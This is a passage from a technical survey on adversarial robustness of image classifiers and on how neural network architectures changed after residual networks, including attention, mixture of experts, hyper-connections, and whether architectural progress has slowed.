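The gap was larger when the attacker could paste four textured patches over up to 10% of the image. DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. But DeiT-S had trained with heavy augmentation and ResNet-50 with none. After training with two of the same augmentation methods, one of which pastes part of one training image into another, ResNet-50 scored 52.4%.

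Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, compared 55 ImageNet models across a range of perturbation budgets, because the ranking at one budget may not hold at another. They say this explains why one earlier study found transformers more robust and another found no advantage. Among ordinarily trained networks, the plain vision transformer (ViT) was the most robust to larger changes. Some transformers that were more accurate than the ViT lost accuracy faster as the budget grew.

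Adversarial examples also transferred less well between convolutional networks and transformers than between similar designs. Examples made on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network that performs about as well as transformers, fooled other networks most often. Liu and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt's gradients resemble those of both types.

The last layer may matter too. Wang also tested a simple nearest-example last layer in a 34-layer residual network without adversarial training. Under very small attacks on CIFAR-10, the modified network stayed accurate while the original's accuracy collapsed. Wang's explanation is that distances change proportionally less than the usual scores when an attacker alters the features. However, picking the nearest example w to the features z is the same as picking the largest value of

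$$w\cdot z-\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$$

which is an ordinary linear score with a constant added. The form of the rule therefore can't explain the difference by itself. Training with distances may have produced different features, or may have made the gradient harder for the attack to follow.

Transformers seemed to have a clearer advantage on natural changes, such as blur or unusual artistic styles, and Bai, Mei and colleagues attributed this to attention layers. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) instead identifies several design choices outside attention that improve robustness. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the best ConvNeXt and the best transformer both averaged 57.4% accuracy across ten sets of ordinary and altered images.

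### Matching the training

Adversarial training made the comparison harder, because a training method that works for one architecture can fail on another. Bai, Mei and colleagues trained both ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on one-step attacks at 4/255. DeiT-S initially reached only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD, because attacked images with heavy augmentation were too hard to learn from. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes raised this to about 44%. Using ResNet-50's training method also prevented the failure, but it left DeiT-S about eight points less robust under 100-step PGD. ResNet-50 failed to train with the transformer's optimiser.

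Changing the activation function closed the gap. Transformers usually use GELU, a smooth curve close to the ReLU. When Bai, Mei and colleagues put GELU into ResNet-50, the network's robustness matched the transformer's almost exactly.

| Network | Activation function | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 35.5% |

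The proposed reason is that ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while GELU's changes gradually. A smooth function makes the gradient at one point a better guide to the loss nearby, so the attacks used in training should be stronger.

A nine-point gain is probably not typical. Bai, Mei and colleagues trained on one-step attacks, which depend heavily on a single gradient. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, a ResNet-50 trained on three-step attacks scored 34.1% and another from RobustBench scored 36.9%, though their training differed in other ways too. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained on seven- or ten-step attacks. They found that smooth activation functions helped only with some datasets and training settings, and they kept ReLU in their final design.

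### Adversarially trained networks on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues also trained several designs adversarially and ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images. The XCiT network in the table came from RobustBench, and Debenedetti and colleagues had trained it in 2022 using their own recipe for robust transformers.

| Network | Type | Parameters | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 24 million | 34.1% |
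| Wide ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 66 million | 39.3% |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 57 million | 46.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 48 million | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 84 million | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 189 million | 60.1% |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 21 million | 43.7% |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 83 million | 49.7% |
| XCiT-L | Transformer | 180 million | 49.6% |
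| Swin-S | Transformer | 47 million | 55.6% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 84 million | 57.3% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 187 million | 62.3% |

Whether a network is convolutional or a transformer matters less for robustness than the details of its design. Swin, a transformer that processes the image in stages of decreasing resolution, beat ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, by only 0.5 to 2.2 points at similar sizes. Much of that gap could be sampling error, which is about 1.5 points per score with 1,000 images. But Swin-B beat ViT-B, another transformer of the same size, by 7.6 points.

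ConvNeXt-S also beat the slightly larger ResNet-152 by 7.6 points, but differences in training may account for part of the gap. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained each design using a recipe close to its usual one, and considered some newer techniques unsuitable for older networks such as ResNets. On Swin-S, those techniques together raised robust accuracy from 48.7% to 55.6%. Most of the gain came from Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels.

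### Where to put depth and width

Networks like ResNet process an image in stages, and each new stage usually halves the image's width and height while increasing the number of channels. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) started from a wide 34-layer residual network with three stages of five blocks each. They tried 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage, trained all 125 combinations adversarially on CIFAR-10, and tested them with 20-step PGD.

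More parameters did not reliably make networks more robust. Some networks with over 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million, and networks of about 20 million parameters differed from each other by up to six points. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and half as many parameters as the standard network, which ranked 45th. Narrowing the last stage to 40% of its usual width worked about as well and saved even more parameters. Huang, Wang and colleagues ranked the networks on the test images themselves, which overstates the robustness of the top networks, but small last stages also did better when they changed one stage at a time.

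Parameter counts are a poor guide here because the last stage has four times as many channels as the first, so each of its convolutions has 16 times as many weights. A few extra blocks in the last stage therefore make a network much bigger without making it much deeper.

Huang, Wang and colleagues explain the result with a trade-off. Adversarial training needs a large network, but adding layers or channels raises an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. For a convolutional network with random weights, they proved that the expected constant is at most

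$$\prod_{j}\left(m_j\sqrt{W_{j-1}}+(m_j-k_j+1)\sqrt{W_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

where, for layer j, mⱼ is the image's width in pixels, Wⱼ the number of channels, kⱼ the filter's width and σⱼ the standard deviation of the weights.

This bound doesn't explain why shrinking the last stage is better than shrinking an earlier one. With equal σ, a typical layer multiplies the bound by about 784σ in the first stage and 354σ in the last, so removing early layers would lower the bound more. The explanation therefore depends on the further conjecture that early layers need more capacity to learn from attacked images. The bound also applies only to networks with random weights.

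*RobArch* (2023) reports a similar pattern for ImageNet networks with four stages. ResNet-50's stages have 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, but the most robust arrangement had 5, 8, 13 and 1. Networks with five or six stages were less robust. The width settings that worked best separately made the network less robust when combined.

Huang, Lu and colleagues found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones with the same amount of computation. In Liu and colleagues' table, ResNet-152 likewise scored more than seven points higher than the wider but shallower Wide ResNet-50, despite having fewer parameters.

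### Inside the residual block

A residual block adds its input x to the learned correction F(x), so its slope is 1 + F′(x) when x is a single number. The 1 gives the gradient a direct path through the whole network, which makes deep networks easier to train but also gives an attacker a usable gradient. However, Huang, Lu and colleagues cite earlier work by Cazenavette and colleagues that found residual connections significantly improve robustness.

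Huang, Lu and colleagues adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks to find out which kind of block makes networks most robust. Applying the activation function before each convolution instead of after it generally helped. In large networks, a bottleneck block, which reduces the number of channels before its main convolution and restores it afterwards, also helped. Splitting that convolution into a chain of smaller ones, each building on the last, helped further.

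Squeeze-and-excitation, a popular network component, multiplies each channel by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the image. It usually improves ordinary networks, but it made adversarially trained ones less robust. Huang, Lu and colleagues suspected that it suppressed or amplified some channels too much, so they added a residual connection around it. This raised the factor to between 1 and 2, which prevents the component from switching a channel off, and improved robustness.

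In a network of about 270 million parameters, these changes together raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD from 56.8% to 60.5%, and clean accuracy by one point. With longer training and better proportions of depth and width, the design reached 61.1% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra data, using about half as many parameters as comparable standard networks.

### The first layers

A vision transformer usually first cuts the image into separate square patches and converts each into a list of numbers in a single linear step. It can instead use a convolutional stem, a short series of overlapping convolutions that shrinks the image more gradually.

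*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports that a convolutional stem greatly improved robustness to types of attack not used in training. The researchers trained networks against l-infinity changes and tested them against l2 and l1 changes (the l1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes). All three architectures they compared improved, including ConvNeXt, which is already convolutional after its first layer.

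Liu and colleagues credit the success of modern designs to patches, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. But their benchmark compares whole networks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of each feature. The stem experiment replaced only the patches, and robustness improved, which complicates their explanation.

### A module that rescales activations

Designers can also add a small module to an existing network. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, proposed one called A3 that weakens channels likely to carry non-robust features. For each image, a learned mask selects some of the channels in a late layer. If s₁ is the total size of all the activations and s₂ the total for the selected channels, the module computes

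$$f=\frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}$$

and multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the others by f. For example, if s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 500, f is 0.90, so the selected channels shrink by 90% and the others by 10%. During training, the module also produces a version that amplifies the activations instead, and extra loss terms push the network to do better with the weakened version than with the amplified one.

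A3 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 to 3.4 points across two networks and three kinds of adversarial training. The gains under plain PGD were often much larger. The table gives the results for an 18-layer residual network.

| Version | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| Trained with A3, module switched off | 51.6% | 46.7% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 58.7% | 47.3% |

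Most of the AutoAttack gain remained when the module was switched off, so it came from how A3 changed training, not from the rescaling. Switching the module on added seven points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, which suggests the rescaling mainly makes PGD less effective. Gonçalves and colleagues ran common checks for hidden gradients and found no warning signs, but this doesn't rule out hidden gradients. They report no attack designed specifically for A3.

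### Design compared with training, size and data

*Robust Principles* (2023) is the broadest test of design changes. It applied three design principles to residual networks with 26 million to 267 million parameters, using several kinds of adversarial training. AutoAttack accuracy rose by one to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by four to nine on ImageNet. The table compares some of these gains with gains from other changes, at the usual perturbation budgets.

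| Change | Dataset | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Design: three principles applied to a 101-layer residual network | ImageNet | 39.8% to 46.3% |
| Training: augmentation and other techniques on Swin-S | ImageNet | 48.7% to 55.6% |
| Size: Swin-S to Swin-L, four times as many parameters | ImageNet | 55.6% to 62.3% |
| Design: three principles applied to a wide 70-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 65.0% to 66.3% |
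| Training: TRADES instead of standard adversarial training, 18-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 44.3% to 47.0% |
| Data: 500,000 extra images for Huang, Lu and colleagues' design | CIFAR-10 | 61.1% to 63.7% |
| Data: mainly a better image generator, wide 70-layer network | CIFAR-10 | about 66.1% to 70.7% |

On ImageNet, design, training techniques and a fourfold increase in size each added between six and seven points. On CIFAR-10, design mattered less than better synthetic data. It mattered about as much as the choice of adversarial training method, as Huang, Lu and colleagues also concluded. The comparison is rough because the starting points differ, and a weak baseline leaves more room for improvement. Adversarial training itself had a much larger effect, taking Bai, Mei and colleagues' transformer from 0% to 35.5%.

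## What has changed in network architecture since residual networks?

The biggest change since 2015 is attention, which lets a network use information from any part of an input when processing each other part. Attention layers are now the core of language models and compete with convolution in image recognition. Designers have since made transformers much larger by using only a few of their weights at a time, and have reduced the computation needed for long texts by restricting attention. The residual connection barely changed for about a decade, but several open models released in 2026 use a modified version.

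### Why deeper networks used to be worse

Before residual networks, adding layers could make a network worse even on its own training data. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that a plain 34-layer network had higher error on the ImageNet training data than a plain 18-layer one throughout training. Overfitting can't explain this, because a network that overfits does well on its training data.

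The result is odd because the deeper network could have matched the shallower one. It only had to copy the shallower network's layers and let the extra layers pass their input on unchanged. Training didn't find that solution. He and colleagues therefore added each block's input x to its output:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

The block can now pass its input on unchanged by keeping the correction F(x) near zero, which is probably easier to learn than making several non-linear layers reproduce their input exactly.

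| ImageNet error, best single guess | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The residual networks in the table have the same number of weights as the plain ones, so the connections made the difference. He and colleagues also trained a 152-layer network that needed less computation than the 19-layer VGG-19. They won the 2015 ImageNet competition by combining several of their residual networks, with a top-5 error (the share of test images for which the correct label is not among the five best guesses) of 3.57%.

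### The direct path

Adding up the corrections from block k to a later block n gives

$$x_n = x_k + \sum_{i=k}^{n-1}F_i(x_i)$$

and the gradient of the loss L at block k is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_n}\left(1+\frac{\partial}{\partial x_k}\sum_{i=k}^{n-1}F_i(x_i)\right)$$

The 1 comes from the direct path, which the gradient can follow through any number of blocks. For example, suppose x is a single number and two blocks have corrections with a slope of 0.1 each. The total slope is 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21. Without the residual connections, it would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, and would shrink further with each added layer.

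Vanishing gradients may not be why the plain networks failed. Kaiming He and colleagues had used normalisation to keep signals at a steady size, and the gradients in their plain networks looked healthy. They suspected these networks were learning extremely slowly, but did not determine why. Their original residual design applied a ReLU after each addition, so the shortcut path was not completely clear until they moved the ReLU in 2016.

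Highway networks, published a few months before residual networks, had a similar shortcut with a learned gate T(x) between 0 and 1:

$$y = T(x)\,F(x) + (1-T(x))\,x$$

If the gate reaches 1, the shortcut closes and the block becomes an ordinary layer. A residual connection has no gate, so it never closes. Deep networks don't strictly need residual connections, however. The 2016 paper that introduced the Inception-v4 image network reported that they made training much faster, but that a very deep network without them could reach nearly the same accuracy.

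### Attention and the transformer

A convolutional filter combines neighbouring values using weights that stay the same for every input. Attention computes its weights from the input itself. Each position, such as a word, produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value it receives. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

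$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where d is the length of each key. Softmax turns the matches into positive weights that add up to 1. If a word's scaled matches with two other words are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the values are 10 and 20, the result is about 11.2. The division by √d is there because longer lists produce larger matches, which would otherwise push nearly all the weight onto one position.

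Attention already existed as an addition to recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and built a translation network, the transformer, from attention and feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, usually with two sets of weights and an activation function between them. In the form that most language models now use, a transformer block computes

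$$a = x+\mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)),\qquad y = a+\mathrm{FeedForward}(\mathrm{Norm}(a))$$

where Norm rescales its input to a standard size. The transformer therefore kept the feed-forward layers, normalisation and residual connections of earlier networks. Unrolling the block, as *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) does, shows that the activity at any depth is the original input plus every attention and feed-forward output so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

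Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, use almost the same block on image patches. Cutting a 224 × 224 pixel image into 16 × 16 patches gives 196 positions, and each can use information from all the others from the first layer. In a convolutional network with 3 × 3 filters and no downsampling, a value in the tenth layer depends on a square only 21 pixels wide.

### More weights, but only a few at a time

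A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the transformer's single feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token (a word or piece of a word), and only the highest-scoring ones process it:

$$y=\sum_{i\in\mathrm{top}\,k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where Eᵢ is an expert and gᵢ its weight. This separates the size of a model from the computation it needs for each token. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, describes its largest model in *Kimi K3* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them, or about 4%, for any one token. Its router picks 16 of 896 experts.

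If the router always picks the same few experts, the others learn little. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a series of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a small training penalty for using experts unevenly within a text. In the first few blocks, DeepSeek replaced the learned choice of experts with a fixed rule based on the token's identity.

According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, Kimi K3 also shrinks each routed expert's input to a list of 3,584 numbers, half the width of the residual stream, then expands the experts' combined output to full width.

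### Cheaper attention for long texts

Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A text of a million tokens requires about 500 billion comparisons for each set of queries in every layer. The model must also keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. Designers have reduced this computation and memory use in several ways.

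**State-space models** summarise everything read so far in a state s of fixed size. The basic update is

$$s_t = A\,s_{t-1}+B\,x_t,\qquad y_t = C\,s_t$$

In a state-space model, each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. Mamba, a state-space design from 2023, computes its input matrix B, its output matrix C and the rate at which its state decays from the current token, so it can keep information from some tokens and discard others.

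**Linear attention** also has a fixed-size state, but stores keys and values in it. Without the softmax, the sum over earlier tokens fits into a single matrix S:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top},\qquad y_t=S_t q_t$$

One weakness is that old entries never go away. If a key of length 1 is stored first with the value 3 and later with the value 5, looking it up returns 8. The delta rule corrects this by storing only the difference between the new value and what the matrix already returns for that key:

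$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

With β = 1, the lookup now returns 5. Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot uses in K3, adds learned forgetting to this rule. Even so, a matrix for keys of length 128 can hold at most 128 keys without interference. Beyond that, keys interfere for the same reason that features in superposition do.

**Hybrid models** therefore keep some standard attention layers for exact recall. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with three linear layers for every softmax layer. The model handles a million tokens with about a quarter of the memory and computation of an all-softmax design, which is roughly what you'd expect if only one layer in four needs more of both as the text grows.

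**Sparse attention** keeps the softmax but applies it to a selection of earlier tokens. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes how Moonshot used this in K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026. In 24 of the 93 layers, a small learned component selects up to 2,048 positions for each query, about 0.2% of a million-token text. Skipped positions remain available for the next query.

DeepSeek-V4 also compresses the keys and values it stores. One type of layer merges groups of neighbouring keys and values into single entries, then attends to only some of them. Another type merges larger groups and attends to all the resulting entries. For a text of a million tokens, *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that the larger model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the key and value storage that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needs.

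### Normalisation, position and activation

The original transformer normalised the residual stream after each addition, which put a rescaling step on the direct path. Most current language models instead normalise only the input to each layer:

$$\text{post-norm: } \mathrm{Norm}(x+F(x)),\qquad \text{pre-norm: } x+F(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$$

Pre-norm leaves the residual path clear, which makes deep transformers more stable to train, as *DepthBench* (2026) notes. Many models, including the Llama series (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025), also use RMSNorm, which is simpler than layer normalisation. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by its standard deviation, while RMSNorm only rescales the list.

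Attention by itself does not account for word order, so early transformers added a code for each position to the input. Rotary encoding instead rotates the queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position, so the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them rather than their absolute positions. Kimi K3 and Solar Open 2 have no position encoding. Their linear layers process tokens in order, so they can pass on information about position.

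Designers replaced ReLU in the feed-forward layers with the smoother GELU and then with SwiGLU, which computes two versions of each hidden unit and multiplies one by a smooth function of the other. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, counts the changes to activation and position encoding among "minor refinements".

### Changing the residual connection

A drawback of pre-norm is that every layer adds its output to the residual stream with the same weight, so the stream keeps growing and later layers contribute less and less. If 100 outputs have equal length and unrelated directions, their sum is about ten times as long as any one of them, and the next output changes it by only about a tenth.

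Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, replace the single stream with several parallel ones, usually four. If the rows of X are the streams, a layer computes

$$X_{l+1}=B_lX_l+C_l\,F_l(A_lX_l)$$

Here A mixes the streams into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among the streams, and B moves information between them. The network learns all three, and they depend partly on the input. Because the layer still receives an input of the usual width, the extra streams add little computation.

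However, B also replaces the 1 on the direct path. Over many layers, the signal on that path is multiplied by the product of all the Bs, which can grow very large. If each layer amplified a signal by 10%, 60 layers would amplify it by a factor of about 300. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a worst-case amplification factor of about 3,000 in a 27-billion-parameter model, along with a sudden rise in the loss during training.

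DeepSeek's researchers addressed this by making every entry of B non-negative and every row and column add up to 1. Such a matrix only averages the streams, so it can't amplify them, and the product of several such matrices has the same property. To impose the constraint, they make all entries positive, then rescale the columns and rows in turn 20 times. This meets the constraint only approximately, but the worst-case amplification fell to about 1.6.

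Averaging has a drawback too, because it makes the streams more alike. If two streams exchange a tenth of their content at every layer, the difference between them shrinks by a fifth per layer, and only about 1% is left after 20 layers. Their average doesn't change, but the streams stay distinct only if B is close to the identity matrix or new outputs keep them apart.

| Test, 27-billion-parameter model | Standard residual | Hyper-connections | Constrained version |
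|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

Most of the gain comes from the extra streams, and the constraint mainly makes them safe to use. The constrained model's final training loss was 0.021 lower than the standard model's, so it gave the correct next token about 2% more probability on average. Training took 6.7% longer, even after Xie and colleagues rewrote much of the low-level code to reduce memory traffic. These results come from DeepSeek's tests of its own method, but the company then used the method in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

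Moonshot kept a single width and changed the sum. In *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each layer's input is a weighted average of all the earlier outputs vᵢ:

$$h_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{i\to l}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{i\to l}=\mathrm{softmax}_i\left(w_l\cdot\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\right)$$

This is attention across layers instead of words. The query w_l is fixed after training, but the keys come from the layers' outputs, so the attention weights vary from token to token. Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so large models add outputs as usual within blocks of layers and apply attention to the block totals.

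Moonshot's project notes, in a copy hosted by CodeKK, report that the block version of attention residuals matched a standard model trained with 1.25 times as much computation. In a 48-billion-parameter model, attention residuals raised MMLU from 73.5 to 74.6, BBH from 76.3 to 78.0 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 36.9 to 44.4. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the last gain is about 15 more correct answers and is less certain than it looks. Raschka puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use.

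The two designs are similar despite their different formulas. *Depth Memory* (2026) interprets hyper-connections as a fixed-size memory that each layer reads and updates, much like linear attention applied across depth. Attention residuals correspond to softmax attention, since each layer looks back directly at the stored outputs of earlier layers.

### What the open models of 2026 share

ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* describes every major open-weight language model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 as a mixture-of-experts transformer. Which models count as major is partly a matter of judgement, but the ones discussed below are all mixture-of-experts transformers. They differ mainly in their attention layers, which *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) catalogues for 59 releases.

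| Model | Attention layers |
|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Sparse attention with compressed keys and values |
| DeepSeek-V4 | A mix of compressed sparse and heavily compressed attention |
| Qwen3.5 | Three linear layers for each full-attention layer |
| Solar Open 2 | Three linear layers for each softmax layer |
| Kimi K3 | 69 linear layers and 24 full-attention layers |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 linear layers and 24 sparse-attention layers |
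| MiMo-V2-Flash | Five layers limited to nearby tokens for each global layer |

Some models also use state-space layers. For example, Nemotron 3 Ultra, cited in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), combines Mamba layers with a mixture-of-experts transformer.

The residual path now varies between models too. Like DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.3-Flash uses four constrained streams, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses Moonshot's attention residuals in blocks of four transformer layers. Adoption by other developers at their own expense is better evidence of a design's value than its inventor's benchmark scores, though it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

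### Changes of principle and refinements

Xie and colleagues distinguish micro-design, the operations inside a block, from macro-design, the connections between blocks. This shows where a change occurs, but a more useful test of how fundamental it is asks whether it gives a computation access to different information or makes a previously fixed choice depend on the input. A change that does either is a change of principle, while one that only makes the same computation more efficient, stable or accurate is a refinement.

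| Change | What it alters | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connection | Later layers receive earlier results directly | Principle |
| Attention | Each position can draw on any other, with weights set by the input | Principle |
| Mixture of experts | The input determines which weights process it | Principle |
| Hyper-connections and attention residuals | Weights that vary with the input replace fixed addition | Principle |
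| Constraint on hyper-connections | Limits amplification between the same streams | Refinement |
| Compressed keys and values | Less memory for the same positions | Refinement |
| Pre-norm, RMSNorm, rotary encoding, SwiGLU | Stability or accuracy, with the same connections | Refinement |

The test distinguishes kinds of change and doesn't measure their value. Pre-norm is a refinement, but it has probably helped more in training deep transformers than some changes of principle have.

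Several designs are hard to classify as either a change of principle or a refinement. Linear attention departs from the transformer's principle by replacing access to every earlier token with a fixed-size summary, but recurrent networks had such a summary decades earlier, and a hybrid model regains full access through its remaining softmax layers. Sparse attention looks like a refinement because softmax could already give most tokens almost no weight, yet a token that the selector wrongly skips has no influence at all in that layer. Vision transformers changed what an image network can do in its first layer without adding a new mechanism.

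Attention residuals combine older ideas in a new form. DenseNet, a convolutional network from 2016, already connected each layer to many earlier ones, and highway networks had shortcuts that depended on the input. Softmax can also push the weight on an earlier output close to zero, which nearly closes a path that He and colleagues designed to stay open always.

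## Has architectural innovation slowed, and what would follow if it has?

Researchers still propose new architectures, and developers adopt some of them. But most new designs perform only slightly better than older ones under equal conditions, or no better. By one estimate, most of the improvement in how efficiently language models train came from one change, the move to transformers in 2017.

A slowdown could mean that researchers propose fewer designs, that developers adopt fewer, or that each new design helps less. There is little sign that researchers are proposing fewer. By early 2021, less than four years after the transformer appeared, one team had more than 40 modifications to test, and a later team easily found 19 others. Developers are also still adopting new designs. Hyper-connections, proposed in 2024, were used in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters in 2026. It is harder to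 judge whether the gains have shrunk, because a design's inventors usually run the first tests and have more reason to tune their own design than the one they compare it with.

### Transformer modifications under equal conditions

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 published modifications in the same software. They started from a transformer with 223 million parameters, usually changed one thing at a time, and kept either the number of parameters or the amount of computation roughly constant. They trained each version on web text, then tested it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also trained each one separately to translate English into German.

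Most modifications did not help. The table shows some that did and some that did not.

| Version | Loss after training on web text | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 1.838 | 3.50 |
| SwiGLU activation | 1.789 | 3.53 |
| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 3.68 |
| Switch Transformer (a mixture of experts) | 1.758 | 3.18 |
| Mixture of softmaxes (combines several predictions) | 1.821 | 2.24 |
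| Transparent attention (weighted connections across depth) | 1.874 | 3.33 |
| Lightweight convolution | 1.989 | 4.07 |

SwiGLU's lower loss means the network gave the correct token about 5% more probability on average. Most of the changes that helped were minor, required more parameters or computing time, or had been developed in the same software that Narang and colleagues used for the test. Two members of the team, William Fedus and Noam Shazeer, had helped invent some of the successful changes, which could have biased the comparison. But other developers have since made SwiGLU, RMSNorm and mixture-of-experts layers standard in open language models, so the test seems to have identified changes that really help.

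Some designs might have failed only because the training settings suited the standard transformer. Narang and colleagues checked this for the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. After they tried 25 configurations, its loss early in training fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the standard transformer's 2.182. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review their implementations, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. Narang and colleagues concluded that the gains from many designs probably depend on the software and tasks for which researchers developed them.

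### A larger test in 2026

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 newer modifications on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, comparing average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. To see how much scores vary by chance, they trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points and found a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points.

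Six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, six did worse by the same margin, and seven made no clear difference. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is about 62%. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a threshold 19 times as strict, and only two improvements passed. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points. HybridNorm, which normalises before attention but after the feed-forward layer, gained 0.7 points, but it failed in all three training attempts at 3 billion parameters.

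Even Softpick's gain is less certain than this suggests, because the calculation treats a standard deviation from three runs as exact. A direct comparison of three Softpick runs with three baseline runs gave a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying that by 19 gives about 0.10, which would not pass.

However, results from the larger models suggest that several small gains are real. Zhao and colleagues retrained seven modifications that had beaten the baseline, two of them by less than two standard deviations. At 3 billion parameters, all seven beat it again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They were compared with a single baseline run, so if that run was unlucky, all seven would look better than they are. But even the smallest gain was more than four times the standard deviation measured on the smaller model. The strict threshold protects against false positives but misses small improvements.

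In Zhao and colleagues' tests of changes to the residual path, hyper-connections lowered average accuracy by 2.0 points and attention residuals lowered it by 6.1, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot, which developed the designs, had reported gains. Zhao and colleagues did not test the full hyper-connections design, because their shared code did not support mixing streams at each layer's input. Attention residuals lowered accuracy so much that a difference in implementation or training settings seems a more likely cause than a lack of benefit at this size.

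The test also could not detect some of the most useful recent changes. Designers have put much of their recent effort into processing long texts more efficiently, but the test used texts of only 1,024 tokens and excluded linear attention and state-space models.

### Old image networks with new training

Newer training methods account for part of the progress in image recognition. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained the unmodified 50-layer residual network with newer optimisation and data augmentation. It reached 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet without extra data, whereas the same network reached about 77% when Bai, Mei and colleagues compared it with transformers. When a new design beats an old network's published score, better training may therefore be the reason.

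Convolutional networks have also caught up with vision transformers. ConvNeXt, introduced in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), did so mainly by combining design choices that already existed separately. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained another family of convolutional networks on a very large set of labelled photographs, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's chips. After further training, the best network reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, and the family matched the published results of vision transformers that used similar amounts of computation.

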